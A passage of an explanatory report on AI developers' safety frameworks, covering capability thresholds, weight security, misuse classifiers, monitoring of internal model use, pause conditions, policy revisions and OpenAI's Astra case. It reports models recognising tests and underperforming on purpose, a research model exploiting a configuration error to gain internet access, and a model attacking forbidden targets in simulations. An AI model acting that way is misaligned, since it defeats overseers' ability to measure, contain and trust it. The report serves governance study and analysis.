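Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the final decision on whether a model has crossed the threshold is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. The internal Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has or has not crossed it, or recommend more research. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

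OpenAI has discretion at nearly every step. It picks the proxies and the scores that count as warnings, and neither framework lists them. It decides when ambiguous results call for more expensive tests. No rule sets the size of the safety margin or how much other evidence it takes to outweigh a worrying score. Two careful assessors with the same results could disagree about whether the help was "meaningful" or the target "reasonably hardened". This discretion lets OpenAI act before it has proof, but it would also let the company discount a high score by finding fault with the test.

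The other companies keep similar freedom. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", Google DeepMind assesses more closely how near the model is to a critical level. If it concludes that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but it also means that the company can respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Meta is more specific about who decides. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the threshold, based on tests of the model before Meta adds safeguards.

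### Numbers in place of descriptions

A developer can reduce discretion by setting numerical limits. Under its December 2025 framework, xAI would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and was dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. MASK compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

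A limit like this leaves little room for argument, because a model that lied in 55% of cases would fail regardless of the company's opinion of it. MASK is a published benchmark, so a researcher with access to the model could run it and compare the result with xAI's limit. The other limit is harder for an outsider to check. xAI developed those questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, for internal use, and nobody without them can repeat the test.

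Both limits measure something different from other companies' thresholds. The limit on restricted questions measures how often a model gives dangerous answers, but not how dangerous its knowledge is. A weak model and a highly capable one could each answer one restricted question in 25 and pass, though the capable model's answers could do far more damage.

The MASK limit is easy to check, but a bigger problem is that it's unclear whether meeting it should reassure anyone. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI. The post criticised an earlier version of the framework, which contained the same limit. A model could lie in 49% of the benchmark's cases and still meet xAI's standard. Another model could answer every question honestly and still be capable of sabotage that the benchmark doesn't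 test.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. xAI itself raised this possibility, saying that the change might be intentional or unintentional. The problem affects descriptive thresholds too, because companies still need test results to apply them. Meta treats the ability to recognise and adapt to tests as a danger in its own right, because it could stop Meta from finding out how a model will behave after release. Meta also keeps some tests from the teams that train its models, so that they do not end up training a model to do well on them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for methods that overcome deliberate underperformance or, failing that, a cautious estimate of what the model could have scored.

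xAI had planned to add more numerical limits. Its June 2026 framework contains neither of the old ones and no new ones. xAI now reviews "risk tiers", adds safety margins and reaches an "overall judgment" on the evidence. Two consecutive sentences in that passage are identical to sentences in the framework OpenAI had published a month earlier, including the one about reviewing the risk tiers for each category. OpenAI's document contains tiers to review, but xAI's does not list any. xAI does make a finding of acceptable risk a condition for public release, but outsiders can no longer compare a published score with a published limit.

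Some companies prefer to describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers. Microsoft says, in a passage that METR quotes, that qualitative thresholds give it important flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing. Meta combines descriptions with numbers, using a score to decide when a model needs closer attention. In its example, a model attempts simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences. The model gets ten separate attempts at each challenge and succeeds if any one of them works. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta concludes that the risk is moderate or lower.

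This is a fairly sensitive test. If the ten attempts are independent, a model that solves a challenge on 13% of attempts has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of "high", and Meta holds back the release until it has run harder tests. The rating becomes final if the model reliably succeeds at realistic tasks that are much closer to the actual danger, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off any standard defences.

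Meta also gives figures for dangerous biology questions. A model above its moderate level must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time on a benchmark called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of attack. These percentages are not comparable with xAI's old limit of one answer in 20, because the companies use different questions. Numerical limits make it easier to follow one company over time than to rank several.

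### Why Anthropic stopped defining future safety levels

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on fixed AI Safety Levels and a sixfold buffer between its tests and real danger. It gave up this precision in stages. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the buffer because the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large it should be. The company also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and would instead make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below, because it had found that dangerous abilities did not emerge in neat groups.

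Version 3.0 completed the change in February 2026. Anthropic had come to consider its lists of controls for future models too rigid, and it replaced them with arguments about risk. For example, if a model can help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, the developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic still uses the levels as names for protections it already has, such as the ASL-3 safeguards it introduced in May 2025.

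When it explained the new version, Anthropic wrote that it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. The main example was biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was either low or high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

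Anthropic introduced the safeguards despite the doubt about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The doubt was a bigger problem for another purpose of the thresholds, which was to persuade other companies and governments to act. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a crossing would do this, but evidence that a model might have crossed a threshold was much less persuasive.

Under the new approach, Anthropic still has to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, and it must now also judge whether its own argument is strong enough. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will settle these questions. It also recognises that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment looks like. For now, its own executives usually decide whether an argument is adequate, though it would eventually like third parties to do this.

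A more precisely worded threshold can still be impossible to test fully. In 2025, Anthropic's upper weapons threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.4 bases it on whether a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic specifies that such a team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from top universities, and that the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. The new threshold is much easier to picture, but no safe experiment could test it from beginning to end.

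Anthropic has had similar trouble with its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it reworded in April and again in July 2026. In the July version, Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

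## Which safeguards do the frameworks promise?

Once a company concludes that a model has reached a threshold, it has to put safeguards in place. All twelve frameworks that METR compared include safeguards for released models. The promises range from certificates that an auditor can inspect to research projects that may never produce a working safeguard.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to three threats: a malicious user getting dangerous help from a model, a misaligned model causing harm by itself, and a thief stealing the weights. For a model at the High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI must secure the weights and have protections against misuse before outsiders can use the model. At the High level in cybersecurity, it also needs protections against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale. At the High level for AI that improves itself, OpenAI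 only has to secure the weights.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised this arrangement because cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It also objected that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

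### Security for model weights

A company that hosts a model can ban a customer or tighten a filter, but it has no such control over a stolen copy. OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, therefore names several security standards. It describes OpenAI's security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and with three related standards on cloud services and privacy. Its listed checks include ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time.

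Promises to meet security standards are among the easiest to check, because an outsider can ask to see a certificate or an audit report. But the same standards are used by many companies that hold nothing as valuable as a frontier model. ISO 27001 requires a working system for finding and treating security risks but lets the company choose much of what controls to use, so a certificate doesn't show whether OpenAI could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

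The same document also contains much vaguer wording. OpenAI promises "appropriate security mitigations" and gives a list of examples that it calls non-exhaustive:

- It encrypts the weights, so that a copied file is useless without the key.
- It requires approval from more than one person for access, so that a thief cannot succeed by bribing a single employee.
- It screens staff and contractors and watches for unusual activity.
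- It runs models in isolated environments with few outgoing connections, which makes it harder to move the weights out.

OpenAI does not state how many people can access the weights or how many must approve a request, so it could loosen either rule considerably and still match its description.

The Preparedness Framework has a longer list of safeguards for High models, and OpenAI introduces the list with the firmer words "We will require". The list includes security staff on call around the clock, regular outside audits and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI also promises to publish summaries of what the audits find.

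In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which cover security and misuse. It describes the security protections partly by the attackers they should stop, and in May 2025 it narrowed this standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and employees compromised by a state. It reasoned that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to find a jailbreak than to steal the weights, and that few employees would be capable of the theft. The change weakens the promise, but readers can see from it which attackers the standard is not meant to stop.

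Anthropic also refers to a scale of five security levels for model weights, published by RAND, an American think tank. The fourth level should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry apply roughly that level to models that can replace rare weapons experts or automate AI research.

Anthropic promises less than it recommends for the industry. If a model could replace those weapons experts, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. If a model could automate AI research, the company would complete ambitious research projects on how to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, so it has not bound itself to meet the most demanding security standard in its policy.

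### Safeguards against misuse

Companies combine several safeguards against misuse because each one misses different things. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate systems that check requests and answers and can block what the model would have let through. They also monitor each customer's activity over time, which can expose someone who has split a forbidden project into harmless-looking questions. Finally, they limit access to the most dangerous abilities to people they have reason to trust.

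If refusals stopped 90% of attacks and classifiers stopped 90% of the rest, only one attack in 100 would succeed. That calculation assumes the two safeguards fail independently. Attackers keep trying until they find a prompt that beats both, then reuse it, so the company also has to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. OpenAI suggests measuring how long it takes to fix a known jailbreak and how many accounts a tester can create without detection.

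OpenAI says it will choose a way to measure the effectiveness of each safeguard it selects and set a level the safeguard must reach. Its framework does not include any of those levels. An appendix lists possible safeguards and tests, but OpenAI warns readers not to treat it as a definitive list of what the company will do. Meta has been more specific in one area, setting minimum scores for handling dangerous biology questions.

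Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained using written rules about permitted and forbidden content. It also promises to keep looking for jailbreaks through internal attacks, bug bounties and intelligence about real threats. Anthropic can test the promise about robustness by running the old and new classifiers against the same attacks, though an outsider would need access to both.

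The policy applies these protections to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic expects to continue meeting its own recommended standard for the less advanced of its two weapons thresholds, but says it "cannot make guarantees" while attackers keep adapting.

Both companies also plan for users with a good reason to ask dangerous questions. A vaccine researcher may need an answer that a biology filter would block, so Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its classifiers. OpenAI's examples include identity checks, limits on each customer's usage, and release to gradually wider groups. Neither framework gives a detailed test for deciding whom to trust.

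### Oversight of models used inside the company

Developers use their newest models internally, often before release, and may give them access to the code and computers used to build the next model. A misaligned model could do damage there before the company had added any of its release safeguards. Companies can limit what a model can access, record and review what it does, and require human approval for risky actions.

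OpenAI's framework lists five claims that could support an argument that a model won't cause severe harm through its own actions. The model might be unable to act alone, might reliably apply human values, or might reliably follow instructions that rule out harm. Oversight might catch a harmful action in time, or the model might lack the access needed to carry one out. The last two claims are useful because they could hold even if OpenAI were wrong about the model's aims. OpenAI must cover every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one claim, but it can choose which.

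Much of this material describes directions for research, and OpenAI says that many of the techniques in its appendix need further work. For misaligned AI, Anthropic plans to describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports. This commits it to disclosure but not to particular controls. Its recommendations for the industry include more concrete measures, such as code review and limits on models' internal access. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic also recommends controls that a company's chief executive could not easily get around.

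OpenAI has been moving towards written safety arguments for training as well as release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for the practice.

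OpenAI has announced some firmer rules in posts outside its frameworks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divided a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving between stages. During research, OpenAI trains models without live internet access. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether the company could detect unsafe actions. These rules specify when a check must happen, which the April 2025 framework often leaves open for internal use.

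### Incident response

A response plan can limit the damage when a safeguard fails, because staff already know how to investigate and whom to tell. OpenAI has separate plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents. The company may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event counts as a safety incident and how serious it is. Response teams look for the cause and contain the harm. The company then works on longer-term fixes and checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

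OpenAI's published summary of the safety plan has no deadline for containing an incident and does not name anyone with the power to shut a system down. It says OpenAI "may" review an incident afterwards to record what it learned.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a much tighter rule. If monitoring identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an urgent alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so stopping is the default when the evidence is unclear.

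On 16 September, Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. EconoTimes reported that by November, employees could propose incidents for public disclosure, and OpenAI sent disagreements to its Safety Advisory Group.

Anthropic describes its response to safety incidents in its compliance framework. Under its voluntary policy, it usually discloses departures from its stated safeguards in the next risk report, so the public might not learn of a departure until months after it began. Anthropic also says it should make "a strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

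### Halting training or release

Eight of the twelve frameworks METR reviewed include conditions for halting development. Halting gives a company time to build safeguards before a model becomes more capable or reaches more people, but it is expensive, especially if competitors keep going.

OpenAI must not release a model at the High level until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be adequate for such a model. That clause only requires OpenAI to specify the safeguards, but a separate rule requires it to have sufficient safeguards in place during development. OpenAI's compliance document adds that if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" unless further measures bring it down.

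OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without its recommendation. Under the Preparedness Framework, the board can reverse decisions and is the only body that can overrule a chief executive who wants to go ahead.

Anthropic's conditions depend on what its competitors are doing. Its two promises to delay apply only to models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research, or in one case soon will:

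- **Anthropic is ahead.** The company has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are safe.** The company has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs.

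If a competitor has only adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies if Anthropic and two competitors are about equally advanced and one competitor has poor safeguards. Anthropic would then have no significant lead and could not say that all its competitors are safe. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not have to. Crossing a weapons threshold would not trigger a delay under these clauses either.

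GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's earlier promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The company now argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to continue. If their case relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

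Meta and xAI set simpler conditions for release. If Meta provisionally rates a model "high", it holds the model back for harder tests. xAI must find a model's risk acceptable before releasing it.

### The Astra case

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, a level for which the company had not yet written a safeguard standard. The table shows which parts of OpenAI's response came from its framework and which it decided at the time.

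| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Framework or fresh judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in at Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks, including some for Astra | Fresh judgement; the framework calls for a review when safeguards may have failed, but not a pause |
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level and paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls | The framework supplied the threshold; OpenAI chose the controls and the extent of the pause |
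| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra | Mostly fresh judgement, based on new security requirements |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | The framework's definition, with expert judgement of the evidence |
| 3 September | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra | The framework required sufficient safeguards; OpenAI judged which were sufficient |

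OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its first conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened controls on network access and tools, strengthened protection of Astra's weights and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

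The framework then in force required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so when Astra arrived. On 7 August OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was Critical, so on a narrow reading the requirement did not apply. However, OpenAI had previously treated models as having crossed a threshold when there was similar doubt. A more cautious reading would have required it to stop all further development, but it chose a partial pause.

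By 18 August, many Astra training runs and tests were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety and alignment work due to move first. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes a two-week pause, which was not a response to Astra's abilities but followed the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra was not involved.

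Monitoring became one of the most compute-intensive safeguards. OpenAI required it for all reinforcement learning, and for all tests involving tools, on models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, it monitored every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would require additional computing equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called this "a fifth of the machine", which sounds like a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI did not report that, and it said the cost varied a great deal between tasks. The April 2025 framework mentions monitoring as a possible safeguard but does not require this coverage or spending.

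OpenAI then gathered stronger evidence of Astra's abilities. The model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra performed much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical definition.

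The large training run had restarted four days earlier. OpenAI said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, but the framework didn't yet have a Critical standard to judge them by. In its post on 1 September, OpenAI set two broad aims for models like Astra. Safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using the model for serious cyberattacks, and they must quickly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself. These aims are clearer than the old instruction to specify a standard later, but neither includes a measurable pass mark.

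Astra's release safeguards were of the types listed in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, and it refused 91.5% of those in the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set stricter limits on accounts that seemed risky. In simulations without the usual production safeguards, it tested whether models would attack forbidden targets when given very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The framework set no minimum score for either test, so OpenAI had to judge whether the results were good enough.

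OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company extended monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of Astra with tools. It had also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before internal use. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get access first so they could fix weaknesses in their systems. OpenAI reserved advanced cybersecurity work for a small group of testers and planned to follow with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. It warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

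OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. EconoTimes reported that a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and that the company investigated and fixed the error. The halt clause in the Preparedness Framework depends on what a model can do, but this pause and the two-week one in the summer both followed something models had done. OpenAI also held back some later models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

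## How firmly are companies bound by their own promises?

A company interprets its own safety framework and can rewrite it. California and the EU now put some legal limits on departing from a published framework, but otherwise no outsider can make a company keep a voluntary promise. Much therefore depends on the framework's wording, which may leave decisions to the company's judgement or relax a promise if competitors do less.

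### Wording that leaves room

In a single table of its current policy, version 3.4, Anthropic makes much firmer promises about protections it already has than about the most capable AI systems. It says it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" against people with basic technical training who want chemical or biological weapons, so weakening those measures would break its word. For AI that can automate research, it writes only that it would "broadly expect to lead the industry" in reducing risk, and it could fail to lead without breaking a promise.

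Other promises let the company choose between two actions. Anthropic says it will keep its safeguards in line with its latest risk report, or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore drop a safeguard, report the change and still keep its promise.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists dangers that the company is still studying, with a "potential response" to each. One is a model that can carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. If such a model is also highly capable in one of the main risk areas, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. Beyond that, it says only that it "will make decisions" about its governance as the category matures. For nuclear and radiological threats, it would strengthen safeguards and "consider further actions" with the US government. xAI's early draft had the weakest wording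 of the frameworks discussed so far, describing procedures the company "may utilize".

### Clauses about competitors

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its own requirements in an area of risk if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities in that area without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

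The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as competitors become more reckless. If anyone can already get help with a weapon from a competitor's model, a second model that gives the same help adds less danger. This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that one company adds to what others have already created. Even when the argument is correct for each company, three developers could each point to the other two and together accept a level of danger that none would have accepted alone.

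Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI's clause sets a requirement that the company may relax after confirming that a competitor has been careless. Anthropic's version 3.0 makes no general promise to delay, and commits the company to delaying only if it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are safe. The difference matters most when a company knows little about its competitors, which is the usual situation, because OpenAI's safeguards would then stay in place while Anthropic would remain free to continue. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often know too little to tell whether either condition is met.

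If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, citing what it thinks is a high level of risk from the industry to help justify going ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits Anthropic sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it thinks they add little to the total. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, but not this fuller account.

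### Who can rewrite a promise

All twelve frameworks that METR compared include a procedure for updating them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto over the policy. Anthropic must record what changed and publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice that a promise has been dropped.

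At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee. Neither company needs outside approval to make changes.

Anthropic's 2024 policy changes show how a company can revise its own promises. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also not designed its tests in one risk area to establish the promised sixfold buffer between a warning and real danger. The new policy extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the buffer. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had encouraged rushed testing.

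That is a reasonable explanation, and outsiders know about the lapses because Anthropic disclosed them. But a company that misses its own standard can always change the standard instead of its behavior. The timing of a revision can also raise doubts. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded more kinds of insider from its ASL-3 security standard, the same month it first put that standard into effect. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, also found that some commitments weakened over time.

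### What Anthropic replaced in version 3.0

In February 2026, Anthropic made the largest revision so far. In version 2.2, it had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable. By Anthropic's own account, that promise applied whether or not other developers did the same. The table compares the main parts of version 2.2 with what replaced them, and shows what Anthropic has changed since.

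| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Changes up to version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central promise | No training or release without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to meet alone | Same division |
| Safeguards for future models | Required safeguards tied to capability thresholds, with the highest levels largely undefined | A strong argument that risk is low, as a recommendation for the industry | Same approach |
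| Future safety work | No required roadmap | A roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments" | Individual goals completed, revised or retired |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones | Covers the position on a date up to 30 days before publication |
| Outside scrutiny | Input from external experts on assessments | A full external review if models are highly capable and the public report leaves out important information | The trust can request a review and must approve the reviewers |
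| Competitors | Anthropic could revise key promises if others did not make similar ones | An appendix with two conditional promises to delay | A statement that Anthropic may also pause in other cases |

The most important change is the division between plans and recommendations. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it could not build adequate safeguards. Under the new one, it can carry out all its plans, fall short of its recommendations for the industry, and continue without breaking the policy. It must discuss any such gap in its risk reports, and it hopes that publicising the gaps will help change government policy.

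The new risk reports give outsiders more information than the old promise did. Readers of version 2.2 knew that Anthropic had promised acceptable risk, but not necessarily how it had reached its conclusion about a particular model. A risk report has to set out that argument. But a reader who finds the argument weak cannot point to a rule that requires Anthropic to stop, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the argument is good enough.

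### The conditions for external review

Anthropic must commission a full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher could not judge whether to agree with its conclusions. "Highly capable" now means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the public version omits too much. A report on a very powerful model would therefore need no external review if Anthropic published nearly all of it.

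The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must not depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies to survive. The reviewers and their superiors must have no family member, romantic partner or housemate at Anthropic. Reviewers can publish criticism of the company's reasoning and of its decision to withhold material, provided they do not reveal confidential information.

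Reviewers' comments may come too late to affect Anthropic's decision. The company sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier, but it does not give reviewers the power to block a release.

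About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover whether the results were safe. If Anthropic relaxes a rule through the proper procedure, the reviewer would check compliance with the relaxed rule.

### What the later versions changed

Some revisions since February have strengthened outside scrutiny. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework required the company only to consult the trust about reviewers. The trust has since gained powers over external review, and it now receives regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards.

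Anthropic has loosened a few other procedures. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each risk report, whereas the current text calls for comprehensive internal feedback but does not specify separate reviewers. Version 3.4 also allows different external reviewers to examine different sections of a report, so a biologist can review the section on biological weapons, but no single outsider has to assess the whole argument.

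The change to the threshold for novel weapons is harder to classify. In February, the threshold covered only weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Since May, it has also covered weapons capable of comparable damage. But a model must now be able to replace a rare specialist, whereas in February it only had to give a capable team significant help.

The changes to the threshold for automated AI research have wider effects, because both the promises to delay and the duty to seek external review depend on it. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or if the pace of AI progress doubles. In April, Anthropic measured that doubling only against the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Since July, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly.

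The July change made the test for speed harder to meet. Anthropic measures progress partly by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in training methods. Suppose effective scaleup used to be ninefold a year, and is still ninefold with AI's help but would be only threefold without it. Two years of threefold growth amount to ninefold, so AI has doubled the rate of progress, which would have met the April test. Under the July version, growth would also have to reach about 81-fold a year, equal to two years of progress at the old ninefold rate.

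Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at its old pace. It is sensible to distinguish this from acceleration, but it means AI could account for half the pace of progress without triggering the stricter rules.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. It therefore did not use the narrower definition to put off the question for long. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

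Even when the threshold is met, Anthropic's promises to delay still depend on its evidence about competitors. The policy also leaves unclear exactly which models those promises cover. It applies them to "highly capable" models, but the second way to meet the threshold is about how fast AI is progressing, not what any particular model can do.

### The case for giving up the old promise

Anthropic thought the old structure would fail at higher capability levels because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments were not moving towards strong regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the required safeguards. Anthropic cites RAND's fifth and highest security level for model weights, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. RAND had called this level "currently not possible" and thought it would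 probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the appearance of a firm promise by defining its highest safety levels, which were still largely undefined, in a way that was easy to satisfy. It says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to explain the problem before reaching those levels. This counts strongly in its favour, because outsiders learn more from an open retreat than from a strict-sounding rule that the company has quietly made easy to meet.

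Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, also defended the change. He holds that rigid promises are poor policy when a company makes them before it understands the risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, he expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. On this view, critics are upset about losing a binding promise that Anthropic never quite made, though Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get that impression.

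The argument that one company cannot secure safety alone has support outside Anthropic. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, describes OpenAI's proposal for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The proposal does not yet give developers a rule to follow, because OpenAI left open where the first limit would be and how a developer would pass the check.

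Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He wants legislation to cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and the pace of development, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Rules that apply to every company would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that made Anthropic's old promise hard to keep.

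### The case against

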